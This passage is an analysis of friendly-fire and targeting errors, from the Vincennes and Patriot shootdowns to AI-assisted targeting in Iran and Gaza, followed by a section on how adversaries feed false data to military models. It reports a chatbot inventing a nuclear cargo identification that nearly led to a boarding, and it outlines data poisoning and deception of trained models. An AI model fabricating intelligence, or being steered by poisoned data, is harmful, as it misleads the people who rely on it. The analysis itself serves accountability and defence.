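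Each pilot then flew past the helicopters once and looked at them for two to four seconds. The leader mistook them for Iraqi Hind helicopters, which carry weapons on their wings where these Black Hawks carried fuel tanks. He asked his wingman to confirm, and the wingman answered "Tally two". The wingman later said he meant only that he could see two helicopters, but the leader thought he was agreeing that they were Hinds.

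The main safeguard was an officer aboard the AWACS aircraft with authority to stop an attack. Standing orders required pilots to report unidentified aircraft to him, partly to slow events down. About a week earlier, F-15 pilots had at first ignored such an officer when he called off an attack, and a senior commander had reminded their unit that such an officer's decisions were final. On 14 April the pilots again did not report to him. He knew about the interception but expected to have more time before anyone fired.

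The fighter pilots did not need to hurry. According to the officer directing that day's flights, they could have returned to Turkish airspace, refuelled and come back before the helicopters could have left the zone. In Perrow's terms, the pilots made a loosely coupled situation more tightly coupled by hurrying. The operation's commander suspected that they were competing with F-16 pilots who were due to arrive 10 to 15 minutes later, but the lead pilot told GAO that he had kept his low pass short because he feared ground fire, a crash or an attack from the air.

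The board president blamed the missing Mode I reply on the helicopters' wrong code. GAO disagreed, citing an Air Force analysis which found that, at the settings the lead pilot described for some of his attempts, his equipment should have shown a reply whatever code the helicopters used. Nobody has established why it did not. Correcting the code, the obvious fix, might not have saved anyone. Other fixes were more promising and almost as simple, such as putting helicopter flight times in the daily schedule, one of the changes commanders had begun within 24 hours.

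Practical drift could also enter a learned model through its training data. Suppose one headquarters marks a detection "confirmed" after one analyst has looked at it, while another waits until two analysts agree. Each practice works locally, but if developers pool the records to retrain the model, they will treat the two marks as equally reliable, and neither headquarters will know that its marks have changed meaning.

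### Patriot batteries and friendly aircraft, 2003

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles and destroyed at least eight. The Defense Science Board called this a substantial success. The batteries also shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three crew members. One aircraft was American and the other British, according to Fox News' *Patriot missile problems caused friendly fire deaths*. The batteries had classified one as a missile that homes in on radars and the other as a ballistic missile. In a third incident, an American aircraft attacked a Patriot battery after mistaking it for an enemy one.

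The Defense Science Board identified three weaknesses. First, Mode IV, the IFF mode that had given the F-15 leader his one-second reply in 1994, "performed very poorly". Training exercises had shown this many times, and the panel was puzzled that nobody had fixed it. Second, connections to other sensors were inadequate. A Patriot battery could be "very much alone", sometimes with a weak link even to its own battalion headquarters, although commanders tended to assume that Patriot, AWACS and Aegis routinely shared and matched their tracks. Third, the batteries ran largely automatically, and the Army had trained crews to trust the software.

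That training made sense for the war the designers had in mind, with many missiles arriving at once and little time to check each one. In Iraq, the batteries faced nine missiles and about 41,000 friendly flights. In the panel's account, they fired at only 11 targets, and two of those, or about 18 per cent, were friendly. As with the alarms for missile launchers, an operator deciding how far to trust a proposed shot needs this figure, not the much lower rate of one mistake in about 20,500 friendly flights.

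Testing could hardly have measured an error this rare. The panel estimated that about 60 batteries had millions of chances to observe a friendly aircraft. If they had two million chances, the error rate was one in a million. Showing with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is lower than that would take about three million trials without a mistake. Earlier exercises had nevertheless shown that IFF was unreliable, since a test can reveal a weak safeguard in far fewer trials than it takes to measure how often the whole system will kill the wrong people.

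The panel recommended giving operators more control, but the crew of the Vincennes had control and still misidentified the aircraft. More control helps if operators have another source to check and enough time to use it, so the panel's separate call for better awareness of friendly aircraft is at least as important. Slowing the system also raises the risk that it will not fire when needed, and 28 soldiers died at Dhahran because a Patriot did not fire.

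The panel's full report is secret, and according to its public summary, investigators often lacked the data to establish exact causes. The three weaknesses the panel identified are therefore best read as conditions that made the shootdowns more likely. The summary does not describe what each operator saw or how long he had to decide.

### Comparing the four accidents

| Accident | Links that failed | Safeguard | Why it did not work |
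|---|---|---|---|
| Vincennes, 1988 | IFF reading from the wrong aircraft, spoken altitude reports | Correct altitude on the consoles | The captain's adviser trusted the spoken reports |
| Dhahran, 1991 | Time conversion, warning to crews, delivery of the correction | Restarting the computer | Nobody gave the crews a time limit |
| Northern Iraq, 1994 | Flight schedule, IFF, radio, visual identification | An officer who could stop the attack | The pilots did not report to him, and he expected more time |
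| Iraq, 2003 | Classification, IFF, connections to other sensors | Oversight by the battery's crew | Crews had learned to trust the software and had little else to consult |

In the first three accidents, someone on the same side had the correct information before the deaths. The Patriot office had the Israeli data, the Vincennes had the true altitude, and AWACS was receiving the helicopters' signals. Getting this information to the person about to act would have helped more than adding sensors. The public summary of the 2003 shootdowns does not reveal whether any other sensor had identified the aircraft correctly.

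Integration could have prevented some of these failures and may have caused others. A link that put AWACS data on the F-15 pilots' screens might have saved the Black Hawks. But the airliner's track number changed because ships were sharing data, and a captain using only his own ship's radar could not have asked about the wrong aircraft for that reason. Systems that merge tracks need to show users when a track number changes.

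The accidents do not support a general rule about whether to trust people or machines, because the crew was wrong in 1988 and the software was wrong in 2003.

All four safeguards depended on someone suspecting a problem. The Dhahran crew had no reason to restart a computer that seemed to be working, and the F-15 pilots saw no need to ask about helicopters they thought they had recognised. Scheduled safeguards avoid this weakness. If Patriot crews had restarted their computers every 12 hours, they would have stayed within the limit without knowing that the clock had a fault. The invented army could likewise recheck a random sample of its database entries each week, whether or not anyone had complained.

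### Hindsight and missing successes

In hindsight, the signs that Flight 655 was an airliner are easy to pick out, but Captain Rogers also had reasons to expect an attack. Iran had moved F-14s to Bandar Abbas, intelligence reports had warned of an attack around the 4 July holiday, and an Iraqi aircraft had hit the USS Stark in the Gulf a year earlier. If he had waited and an F-14 had attacked, investigators would probably have listed these as warnings he ignored. A proposed safeguard therefore has to be judged on both the risk of shooting down an airliner and the risk of failing to stop an attack. A ban on firing at climbing aircraft would have saved Flight 655, but an enemy who learned of the ban would climb before attacking.

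The investigators were not entirely independent either. Fogarty worked for US Central Command, which was responsible for operations in the Gulf, but his report was candid about the facts. Its findings contradicted Crowe's first public claims that the aircraft was diving and outside its usual corridor, as the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate* reported. Judgements about blame deserve more caution. After the Black Hawk shootdown, the Defense Department would not let GAO interview the officers who had handled the disciplinary cases, so GAO could not rule out improper influence on them.

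Accident reports also do not show how often crews make the same mistakes on ordinary missions, so investigators cannot tell from them alone whether a mistake is more common before accidents. An Air Force official counted more than 130 mistakes in the Black Hawk shootdown, but nobody counted the mistakes on an ordinary day. Suppose investigators find that crews skipped a particular check before all four of an army's accidents. If crews skip it on 90 per cent of all missions, there is a 66 per cent chance (0.9⁴) that all four accidents would follow a skipped check even if skipping it made no difference. If they skip it on only 10 per cent of missions, that chance is one in 10,000, and the finding is strong evidence that skipping the check matters.

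Records of ordinary missions and near misses would help inquiries. One near miss showed that obeying a warning could endanger an airliner. On 8 June 1988, less than four weeks before the Vincennes shot down Flight 655, the USS Halyburton repeatedly challenged British Airways Flight 147 as it was landing at Dubai. The crew answered, turned as the ship directed and nearly collided with another airliner. Air traffic controllers protested, and the American embassy apologised.

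## AI-assisted targeting in Gaza and Iran

Most of the evidence about AI in the wars in Gaza and Iran comes from officials and soldiers who spoke to reporters anonymously. Nothing comparable exists to what the Defense Department and GAO published about the Vincennes and the Black Hawks, which was detailed enough for outsiders to check the investigators' reasoning. The best-documented error is an American missile strike on a primary school in Iran. Reporters could compare what officials told them about the strike with satellite images, videos and the names of the dead.

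### The strike on the Minab school

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on the morning of 28 February 2026, a school day. The Associated Press later reconstructed what happened in Minab, a city near the Strait of Hormuz. When staff at the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school heard that Tehran was being bombed, they telephoned parents and asked them to fetch their children. Some parents were still on their way when missiles hit the school and the neighbouring base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), part of Iran's armed forces.

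Nobody has published a complete list of the dead. AP reports that Airwars, a London group that tracks civilian casualties, identified 157 people by name, including 123 children aged 13 or younger, and puts the toll between 157 and 168. Iranian state media gave higher figures, including the count of at least 175 deaths that the Washington Post's *Iranian school was on U.S. target list* cited in March. In July, Cohen's *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, for CNN, cited 168 children and 14 adults, a total of 182. Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026) gave about 180. Part of the confusion is over the number 168, which AP gives as state media's count of all the dead and Cohen gives as the count of children alone. The Airwars range is the safest to use because it is based on names, though fear of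 the authorities may have kept some families silent.

Reports also differ on how many missiles hit the school. *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike* (Torpey, 2026) says that two Tomahawk cruise missiles did. AP says at least one American missile hit it, but could not verify the number. AP also found damage to at least five buildings in the compound. A father waiting at the school door told The Washington Post that he heard three or four large explosions, some of which may have been at the base.

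There is strong evidence that the missiles were American. Eight munitions experts told the Post that a video appeared to show a Tomahawk hitting a building near the school. ProPublica reports that the research group Bellingcat authenticated a video of such a strike. The United States is the only country in the war known to have Tomahawks. President Trump first blamed Iran, but in July he accepted that old intelligence or an American mistake was "possible".

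The missiles probably hit what the planners had chosen. One person familiar with the strike told the Post that the building was an approved target, described on the target list as a factory. Another said that an arms depot in the same area was also a target, but did not know whether the missiles had hit the school by mistake or officials had confused the school with the depot. Torpey, summarising a Bloomberg investigation of 18 September, later wrote that US databases listed the whole compound as an IRGC site.

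### Why the site stayed on the target list

The listing was once correct. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) describes satellite images from 2013 in which the school building and the base form a single compound. Torpey and the Post describe later images.

| Year | The site | American records |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 | The building stands inside the base | Military site |
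| 2015 to 2017 | New walls and entrances separate the school from the base | No change |
| 2018 | Painted walls, a football pitch and playground markings are visible from space | No change |
| 2019 | The school is open | An analyst records the changes in a separate tool |
| 2026 | The school is open, with its own website and an entry on Google Maps | Recommended target for the first day of the war |

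The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) maintains the official target database, the Modernized Integrated Database (MIDB). According to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, MIDB dates from the 1980s and still relies heavily on manual updates. The Post explains that every site has a number and an organisation responsible for keeping its entry current. A person familiar with the process said the organisation responsible for Minab was probably either Central Command's intelligence staff or the DIA. If neither was sure which of them was responsible, each could have left the entry to the other.

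The analyst recorded the changes in a tool that had no link to MIDB, so the note never reached the people who planned the strike. The Decoder reports that staff reviewed the building several times without updating the entry, and that at least two other intelligence databases have never had a link to MIDB. Outdated data was already a problem in the mid-2010s, when some American target data in Syria was 10 or 20 years old.

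The DIA's replacement for MIDB, the Machine-assisted Analytic Rapid-repository System (MARS), is supposed to automate much of this work, but it is years behind schedule. GAO criticised the target database's long-standing deficiencies in 2020. MARS might have saved the school if it had attached the analyst's remark to the entry and somebody had acted on it, but simply copying the old entries into a new database would have preserved the error.

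The site had also received little attention. The New York Times (2026) reports that the DIA had historically focused more on Iran's missiles, China and North Korea than on Iran's navy, which Trump then made a top priority of the war. Planners therefore needed the entries that analysts had been least likely to check.

Old photographs may not fully explain the mistake. The Decoder, citing The New York Times, says the images used for the strike were seven years old, which would date them to about 2019. By then the playground had been visible for at least a year. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) suggests that reviewers could have missed it because they had a record that listed the site as military and little reason to doubt it unless they compared images from different years. If so, newer photographs might not have helped unless reviewers were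 also told to look for changes.

### Warnings, vetting and staff cuts

Commanders may have known that much of their data was old. Three sources told CNN that the Pentagon's software for developing targets carried repeated warnings to re-verify old intelligence, according to The New Arab. The sources said senior commanders bypassed the warnings for "expediency" in a rush to provide targets for the start of the war.

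This is hard to reconcile with another claim in Torpey's account, that some staff expected Maven to flag stale records, although it is not clear why they thought it would. Perhaps the warnings appeared in one program and disappeared when staff moved the targets into Maven, or perhaps senior commanders saw warnings that more junior staff did not. In the first case, engineers would need to carry the warning from one program to the next, and in the second, the army would need a rule about who may override it.

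A warning can also appear so often that people stop taking it seriously. Suppose 600 of 1,000 entries carry the same warning about old data, and five of the 600 are dangerously wrong. Staff would have to re-verify an average of 120 entries to find each error. Starting with entries where a public map shows a school, hospital or mosque would be quicker. The Decoder reports that some targeting experts have proposed automatically comparing entries with maps in this way. If the comparison picked out 50 of the 1,000 entries and each took half an hour to check, five analysts could finish in five hours. The Minab school would have been among the 50, because it was on Google Maps.

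American procedure includes an optional step called target vetting, in which analysts check the intelligence behind a target. A former senior intelligence official could not imagine a commander skipping it on the first day of a campaign, but it remains unclear whether anyone requested it for Minab. Albergotti's sources describe another chance to catch the error, a review 24 to 48 hours before a strike. Staff who notice something odd during this review can ask for software to compare satellite images pixel by pixel. The software could probably have found the new walls, but someone had to suspect a problem before it would be run, and nothing in the record gave reviewers a reason to.

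The Pentagon had also cut the staff whose job was to protect civilians. Torpey reports that teams working on civilian harm across the department had shrunk by about 90 per cent, to fewer than 20 people, and that Central Command's team had gone from ten people to one. Nobody from these teams reviewed the Minab site before the strike. TribLIVE reports that a Central Command spokesman, Captain Tim Hawkins, denied that the command had only one person doing this work but would not give another number.

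Wes Bryant, who used to work in the Pentagon's Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, told AP that the cuts stopped its work on updating no-strike lists, and that officials already knew the lists were out of date when he worked there. The Minab entry had been wrong since about 2016, long before the cuts, so a larger staff had failed to correct it for years. The cuts probably matter more because they removed a late check than because they stopped the updates. A reviewer looking for schools near a target would have been more likely to find this one than a planner looking for naval bases.

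### What 86 seconds a target means

American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or one every 86 seconds on average (86,400 ÷ 1,000). This average would equal the time people spent deciding on each target only if one person had considered all the targets in turn, starting when the war began.

Albergotti's sources say the Minab compound would have been a "deliberate target", one that planners select in advance, and was probably on a list the United States had compiled over decades. A former senior defence official told the Post he would be surprised if the site was not already on a list. The Israeli army said the two countries had spent "thousands of hours" identifying targets before the war. Many people also worked at the same time, so the interval between explosions does not show how long anyone spent on a target.

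Thousands of hours is not long when divided among thousands of targets, however. By 11 March the United States had hit 5,500 targets and Israel 3,400, according to the Post. If the preparation took 5,000 hours and covered all 8,900, it came to about 34 minutes per target. The true figure could be higher, because American planning went back decades and some of the targets must have emerged during the fighting.

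Long preparation also does not ensure that a record is still accurate. An analyst who spent a week studying the Minab base in 2013 could not have known about a wall built in 2015. Judging how carefully the Americans checked a target requires knowing when someone last compared it with current information and how much time that person had. Torpey reports that the pace of the first day reduced the time for extra confirmations. The Post adds that planners put hundreds of new locations on the list in the weeks before the war and that older ones may not have been vetted again.

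The time available for this kind of late check depends heavily on staff numbers. If a civilian-harm team had been asked to check all 1,000 targets in the two days before the war, one person working 12 hours a day would have had 86 seconds per target. Ten people working the same hours would have had about 14 minutes per target, enough to look up an address and compare two photographs.

### Human error or over-reliance on AI

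Reports from the first weeks mostly blamed people. Albergotti's sources said that analysts had missed changes in satellite images and public information about the school, and that the military mainly used AI to find unknown or moving targets. In *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, Crootof (2026) places the strike in a series of American errors. Two of these were in Afghanistan, where an attack on a medical facility killed at least 42 people in 2015 and a strike on people misidentified by the military killed ten civilians, seven of them children, in 2021. Both happened before the Pentagon used Maven for targeting on anything like the scale of the Iran war, so mistakes of this kind do not require AI.

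In September, officials involved in the Pentagon's inquiry gave Bloomberg a different account, which Torpey summarises. They blamed bad intelligence, outdated satellite images and over-reliance on Maven. Staff had entered the Minab site into Maven along with other candidates, and the system returned it as a recommended target for the first day. Work on the target list took minutes, where it had once taken hours.

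Even if people made the original error, AI may have made it harder to catch. A high ranking may have strengthened confidence in the entry because it looks like the result of a check. Maven's ranking method is secret, but an invented example shows the danger. Suppose site A has a military value of 80 points if its record is correct, and site B has a value of 60. The chance that the record is still correct is 70 per cent for A and 99 per cent for B. Adjusted for that chance, A is worth 56 points (80 × 0.7) and B about 59. Software that ranks only by military value would still put A first, and the harm to civilians if A's record is wrong would be a further reason to rank it lower.

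Albergotti argues that AI would have been unlikely to make the analysts' mistake, because it can take in far more information and an internet search would have found the school. This is plausible for software with access to the web or several years of images. Software that works only from the target database would repeat the database's error, and the officials' account suggests that Maven did so.

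Palantir told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies" and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. Two people familiar with its contracts agreed that the government is primarily responsible for data quality. This is consistent with the officials' account, since they said staff relied too much on Maven and did not say it malfunctioned. If both accounts are right, some users believed the software would catch outdated records, Palantir did not consider that its job, and nobody cleared up the misunderstanding before the war.

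After the strike, Palantir added functions that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies. A person familiar with the work said the functions had already caught some anomalies. Such a check was therefore technically possible, but that does not mean Palantir was obliged to provide it earlier. Nobody has said how many stale records the new functions miss. Staff who wrongly expected warnings from Maven in February now have some reason to expect them, so they need to know which kinds of error it still cannot detect.

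Claude's part is even less certain. The Decoder writes that Claude, working inside Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. The New York Times reports that Claude does not directly create targets but works with Maven and other software to identify points of interest. Albergotti says Claude scans and summarises documents. The Post attributes the suggestions, coordinates and priorities to Maven, and says pairing Maven with Claude sped up the campaign. Some of these accounts may describe the same work in different words, since a summary of documents about a site can affect whether it becomes a target. No published evidence shows that Claude processed the Minab entry.

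The name "Maven" adds to the difficulty because it covers several separate capabilities, which CSIS lists as including target management, computer vision and generative AI. Foreign Policy In Focus' *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026) reports that Maven supported almost all of 13,500 American strikes in Iran, which could be true even if AI selected very few of the targets. The poor accuracy of Maven's vision models in bad weather also has little bearing on Minab, because no account reports that one of them labelled the school.

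### Speed and the number of errors

Supporters credit the software with a faster campaign. In Fox News' *Palantir executive says AI enabling rapid battlefield planning*, Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, says that planning took a fraction of the time it would have in earlier conflicts of this scale and that American forces carried out more than twice as many strikes a day. If the error rate stays the same, doubling the number of strikes a day also doubles the number of wrong strikes. A shorter war might still kill fewer civilians in total, but Sankar gave no figures for errors or civilian deaths.

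Albergotti compares military AI to self-driving cars, which have some terrible accidents but fewer fatal ones overall. Companies can support the claim about cars with records of miles driven and crashes. The closest military evidence suggests the opposite. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an Airwars investigation with The Intercept into early American experiments with AI in Somalia, reports that civilian harm increased after the introduction of AI and finds no evidence that the technology reduced harm.

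The increase does not show that AI was the cause. The Trump administration loosened its rules for strikes in Somalia in 2017, the same year the military deployed Maven there, and special operators at first disconnected the software. A fair test would compare civilian deaths per strike with and without the software, under the same rules and against similar targets. Only the Pentagon has the records to attempt this.

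### The unreleased inquiry

The Pentagon announced an investigation of the Minab strike in March and assigned it to a general from outside Central Command. According to Cohen, he submitted a first draft to the command in April. In May, the head of Central Command said the inquiry was "coming to an end". Members of Congress demanded the findings on 13 July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). In September, officials told Bloomberg the report had been nearly complete for months, while a Pentagon spokesperson said the incident was still under investigation. By comparison, the Defense Department took less than a month to accept responsibility for the 2021 strike in Kabul and describe its operations there.

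Central Command also lacked a second source of evidence. After a noteworthy strike, the DIA normally reviews all the relevant images and other intelligence in the third stage of battle damage assessment. Three sources told Cohen that nobody had ordered this stage by early July, and that Central Command had let only a handful of officers see what investigators learned from interviews. A US official replied that the independent inquiry was meant to replace the DIA's review, and that the delay reflected failures going back years.

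The sources linked the missing review to an earlier dispute. In 2025 the DIA's assessment of American strikes on Iranian nuclear sites contradicted Trump's claim that they had "obliterated" Iran's nuclear programme, and the agency's director later lost his job. That dispute would explain why leaders did not want another DIA assessment, but the sources may have been angry about how the leadership treated the agency. The official's explanation is also reasonable, since an agency that helps maintain the target database should not be the only judge of an error in it.

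Restricting the interviews withheld information that other commanders could have used. Officials knew within days that old intelligence had caused the error, according to The New Arab, and American forces went on attacking targets for weeks. They could have begun rechecking similar entries in the first week. The Post reported in March that the United States was adding analysts to vet targets, but not whether they gave priority to entries as old as Minab's. Foreign Policy In Focus argues for a rule requiring a pause, an independent audit and a public account after grave harm to civilians. A complete pause could expose troops to attack, but pausing only strikes on fixed sites with old entries would carry much less risk, because those sites would still be there after a review.

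In September, the United Nations' fact-finding mission on Iran found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. "Reasonable grounds to believe" is a lower standard than a criminal court would require. The mission concluded that the United States had not done everything feasible to verify the target and that this failure "went beyond mere negligence". In March, *When Intelligence Fails* (Orenstein, 2026) had analysed the strike as an intelligence failure from which the military had a duty to learn. The reports of bypassed warnings matter because a commander who attacks knowing that the data are old is harder to excuse than one who does not know.

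Some parts of the story are much better supported than others. Satellite images show the walls and the playground, and anyone with access to the images can check them. Several outlets describe the 2019 remark, and an unnamed US official confirmed the main point to AP, but these reports are not fully independent. The Decoder credits the Los Angeles Times, yet it mentions the DIA's reply to Bloomberg, so its account probably goes back to Bloomberg's June report on the same remark. Counting outlets can therefore overstate the evidence, just as counting reviewers who all rely on the same database overstates safety.

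The evidence for over-reliance on Maven is weaker because it comes from officials' descriptions of an unpublished report. Officers who approved the target have a reason to blame the software, and Palantir has a reason to blame the data. Usage logs would be better evidence than either side's account. If Maven records which files its users open, investigators could see whether anyone looked at the images of the school and for how long, just as the tapes from the Vincennes showed which aircraft its crew had selected.

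### The chatbot and the Chinese ship

Language models caused a different kind of error in the same war. In spring 2026 an American intelligence report falsely stated that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme, and the US military nearly boarded the ship because of it. CNN's Lillis and Cohen (2026) revealed the incident that September in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*.

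*“Entirely False” Cargo Identification* (Brittiney V, 2026), a newsletter that retells CNN's report, describes how the error developed. An analyst at Special Operations Command Pacific, in Hawaii, entered intelligence about the ship's cargo into a chatbot. The chatbot combined public shipping data with secret intercepted signals and identified the cargo as nuclear. The analyst then used AI again to turn this finding into a standard intelligence report, which circulated across the military. Armed personnel prepared to board the ship, and aircraft were already in the air.

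The second use of AI may have done more damage than the first. A colleague might have asked where a strange answer in a chat window came from, but in the layout of a finished report, the same claim looked like the work of trained analysts who had checked their sources. Each reader could assume that somebody earlier had compared the claim with the ship's manifest, but apparently nobody had. Unlike the outdated record that people trusted at Minab, the claim about the ship had never been true.

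Before the boarding began, someone doing an ordinary check of the report's basis found that the chatbot had invented the identification. Geo News' *AI-generated false intelligence nearly triggered US operation against Chinese ship* (2026) also says that officials discovered the error shortly before the planned operation. The time needed to prepare a boarding probably helped by giving people a chance to reread the report. Nobody has said whether the check was a required step or one person's initiative. The difference matters because an army can rely on a required step to happen next time.

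According to the newsletter, CNN had four sources for the military's response. Two said that armed personnel were preparing to board, while one of those and a fifth person said that aircraft were airborne. One source thought the episode "almost started a war". This was a judgement about how China would have reacted, and a boarding might have ended with an apology. The ship's name, its real cargo and the identity of the chatbot remain secret, and the Pentagon did not comment, so it is impossible to tell whether the chatbot misread a document, mixed up two ships or made up the cargo.

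The error would have been easier to catch under a rule that any report written with AI must be labeled as such and must link each important claim to the original document. A reader who followed the link for "nuclear components" would have found no document that supported the claim. The rule would not have saved the school in Minab, because the link for that target would have led to an official record that matched it.

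### Lavender and the Gospel in Gaza

Israel used AI to propose targets in Gaza more than two years before the war with Iran. The two best-known systems are the Gospel, which recommends buildings, and Lavender, which identifies people as suspected militants. Most of the public evidence about how the army used them comes from Yuval Abraham's reporting for the magazine +972 and the Hebrew news site Local Call.

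For *Lavender* (2024), Abraham interviewed six Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war and worked with AI targeting. They said that the Lavender system scored almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be a militant, and that at its peak it marked about 37,000 people. Early in the war, staff checked a random sample of several hundred names by hand and found that about 90 per cent had a link to Hamas. The army then approved wide use of the list. Officers reported spending about 20 seconds on each name before authorising a bombing, mostly to confirm that the person was a man.

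If the 10 per cent error rate applied to the whole list, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people on it were marked wrongly. Because the rate came from a sample of 300 names, the true rate could reasonably lie between about 7 and 13 per cent, or roughly 2,500 to 5,000 people. The army did not attack everyone on the list, so these figures are not a count of deaths. The error rate also depended on the score at which someone counted as a militant, and the officers said commanders changed this threshold. Lowering it would have produced more targets and probably a higher share of errors.

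The 10 per cent figure may also be too low, depending on what the checkers counted as a link to Hamas. One officer said the training data labelled civil defence workers as Hamas operatives. A model trained on such labels would learn to mark people who behaved like civil defence workers. If the checkers used the same loose definition, they would have counted some of those identifications as correct.

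A 20-second check of the person's sex could remove few of these errors. If nine in ten of the 3,700 wrongly marked people were men, the check would remove 370 women and leave 3,330 men, so about 9 per cent of the remaining names would still be wrong. Reviewing the whole list at that speed would take about 206 hours. Spending five minutes on each name would take about 3,100 hours, which 26 people working 12-hour shifts could complete in ten days. Five minutes is still very little time for a decision to kill someone, but the army could probably have spent more than 20 seconds on each name.

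The army could identify a militant correctly and still act on an outdated location. The officers described another program, called Where's Daddy?, which alerted them when a marked man entered his family's home. Hours sometimes passed between the alert and the bombing. In some cases the man had left by then, and the bomb killed his family but not him.

Less is known about the Gospel's accuracy. Aviv Kochavi, a former head of the Israeli army, said that it produced 100 targets a day during the May 2021 fighting, whereas the army had previously found about 50 a year in Gaza. Abraham's sources in *A Mass Assassination Factory* (2023) said the system produced targets faster than human analysts could. Neither Kochavi nor these sources gave an error rate. The rise in output alone does not show that quality fell, since the earlier process may have missed many real military sites.

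The Israeli army denied the central claim about Lavender, telling The Guardian that it does not use AI to identify militants or predict whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-checking intelligence sources, not a list of people it may attack, and said that analysts must examine each target independently and apply international law.

In its denial, the army was partly describing what its rules require, while the officers described what they did under pressure in the first weeks of the war. The two accounts could both be accurate if analysts were required to examine each target but treated a glance as enough. The army's claim that it does not use AI to identify militants is less convincing. In 2023 the head of data science in Unit 8200, the army's signals intelligence unit, had told an audience at Tel Aviv University that his team used machine learning to find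 unknown members of militant groups from known ones.

The officers' evidence also has limits, because six people cannot represent every team that used Lavender, and those who talk to a magazine critical of the war may be more troubled by what they saw than their colleagues were. However, they spoke from direct experience and described their own conduct unfavourably, so they are less likely to have invented the 20-second reviews. The 10 per cent figure is less certain, because Abraham did not publish the sample or the definition the checkers used. The army could resolve much of the dispute by releasing both, and its records of how long analysts spent on each name.

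## How adversaries exploit weak points in peacetime

The database error that put the Minab school on an American target list did not require tampering. An adversary who wants to cause such errors can start years before a war, while the other side is still gathering data, training models and choosing suppliers. The adversary can keep useful data from the other side, feed it false data, infiltrate a supplier, or study the system to find where it fails.

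States have done all four to ordinary military and commercial technology. There is much less public evidence about military AI, and writers often fill the gap with inference. In *Navigating cyber vulnerabilities in AI-enabled military systems*, Saltini (2024) says that adversaries "likely already are" working to exploit weaknesses in military AI models. That is a reasonable guess about states with large hacking programmes, but she gives no example.

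### Signals held back for war

Military aircraft carry receivers that identify the radars around them. Many measure incoming pulses and look for a match in a library of known radars. *Applications of Machine Learning for Electronic Warfare Emitter Identification and Resource Management* (Casterline, Watkins and colleagues, 2022) points out that this method works only if someone has already observed the signal and recorded its characteristics.

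Armed forces build equipment with settings they avoid using in peacetime. *JP 3-13.1*, an American doctrine manual replaced in 2020, calls these *wartime reserve modes*. It says that forces hold them back because an opponent who knew about them in advance could exploit or neutralise them.

Suppose an enemy radar sends 1,000 pulses a second in every exercise and 1,370 a second once war begins. A receiver that requires a close match to a known signal will report an unknown one, which at least warns the crew. A trained classifier may instead mislabel the signal as a familiar radar, and its developers cannot retrain it on the new signal until the enemy uses it.

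The manual confirms that the practice exists, but the modes are secret. The October 1973 war shows the effect an unfamiliar signal can have, though the signal came from a new weapon, not a hidden setting on a familiar one. Egypt and Syria used the Soviet SA-6 missile in combat for the first time, against Israeli aircraft whose warning and jamming equipment was designed for older missiles. Israel lost many aircraft in the first days.

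Casterline and colleagues tried to train a network to detect types of signal it had not seen before. They gave it signals in groups of three, two of one type and one of another, and penalised it unless it placed the matching pair closer together than the mismatched pair by a set margin. The penalty is max(*s* − *d* + *m*, 0), where *s* is the distance between the matching signals, *d* is the distance between the mismatched ones and *m* is the margin. If *s* is 4, *d* is 5 and *m* is 2, the penalty is 1, and it falls to zero once *d* exceeds *s* by 2. Signals of the same type end up in a cluster, so a signal far from every cluster is probably of a new type. *Design Principles of Zero-Shot Self-Supervised Unknown Emitter Detectors* (2025) addresses the hardest version of the task, finding transmitters that were absent from training. Even a perfect detector of this kind would not show the crew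 what the new radar does or how to jam it.

Reserve modes also have drawbacks. Crews get little practice with them, friendly receivers may not recognise them, and the enemy can start recording them on the first day of use.

The same logic applies to any model trained on peacetime behaviour. Software trained on five years of a missile brigade's exercises can recognise how the brigade prepares for one. If the brigade's commander has a different routine for war and never rehearses it in the open, the training data will contain no example of it.

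### False positions and staged activity

An adversary can also supply misleading data. Ships broadcast their identity and position through the Automatic Identification System (AIS), which has no built-in way to verify what they send. In June 2021, AIS tracks showed a British destroyer, HMS Defender, and a Dutch frigate leaving Odesa and sailing to within about two nautical miles of Russia's naval base at Sevastopol, but webcams showed both ships still in Odesa. The researcher Bjorn Bergman then found false tracks for roughly 100 warships from European countries, Russia and the United States. Nobody has publicly established who made them.

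Warships often switch AIS off, so a model trained on how they behave near a naval base might have few real tracks to outweigh a hundred false ones. The same hundred would be negligible among the millions of tracks that merchant ships produce. It is not known whether any military model was trained on the false tracks. The webcams exposed the Odesa tracks because their footage did not depend on AIS, and a model trained on AIS alone would have had no such check.

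Militaries staged activity to mislead opponents long before they used AI. In 1973 Egypt repeatedly massed troops near the Suez Canal for exercises. Israel raised its readiness that spring, at great expense, and no attack came. In October Egypt attacked under cover of another exercise. A warning model trained on accurate records of the earlier build-ups would still have learned that they end peacefully.

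Flooding a source with rubbish can hide real data. In January 2026, X's head of product accused China of using 5 to 10 million fake accounts to bury Chinese-language searches under pornographic spam during political unrest. *AI Warfare*, by Wang, Makanju and Shao, treats this as an established case, although the only evidence it offers is his statement. If he was right, the intended victims were probably Chinese readers, but a foreign intelligence program collecting posts about the unrest would also have gathered mostly spam.

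### Web pages written for language models

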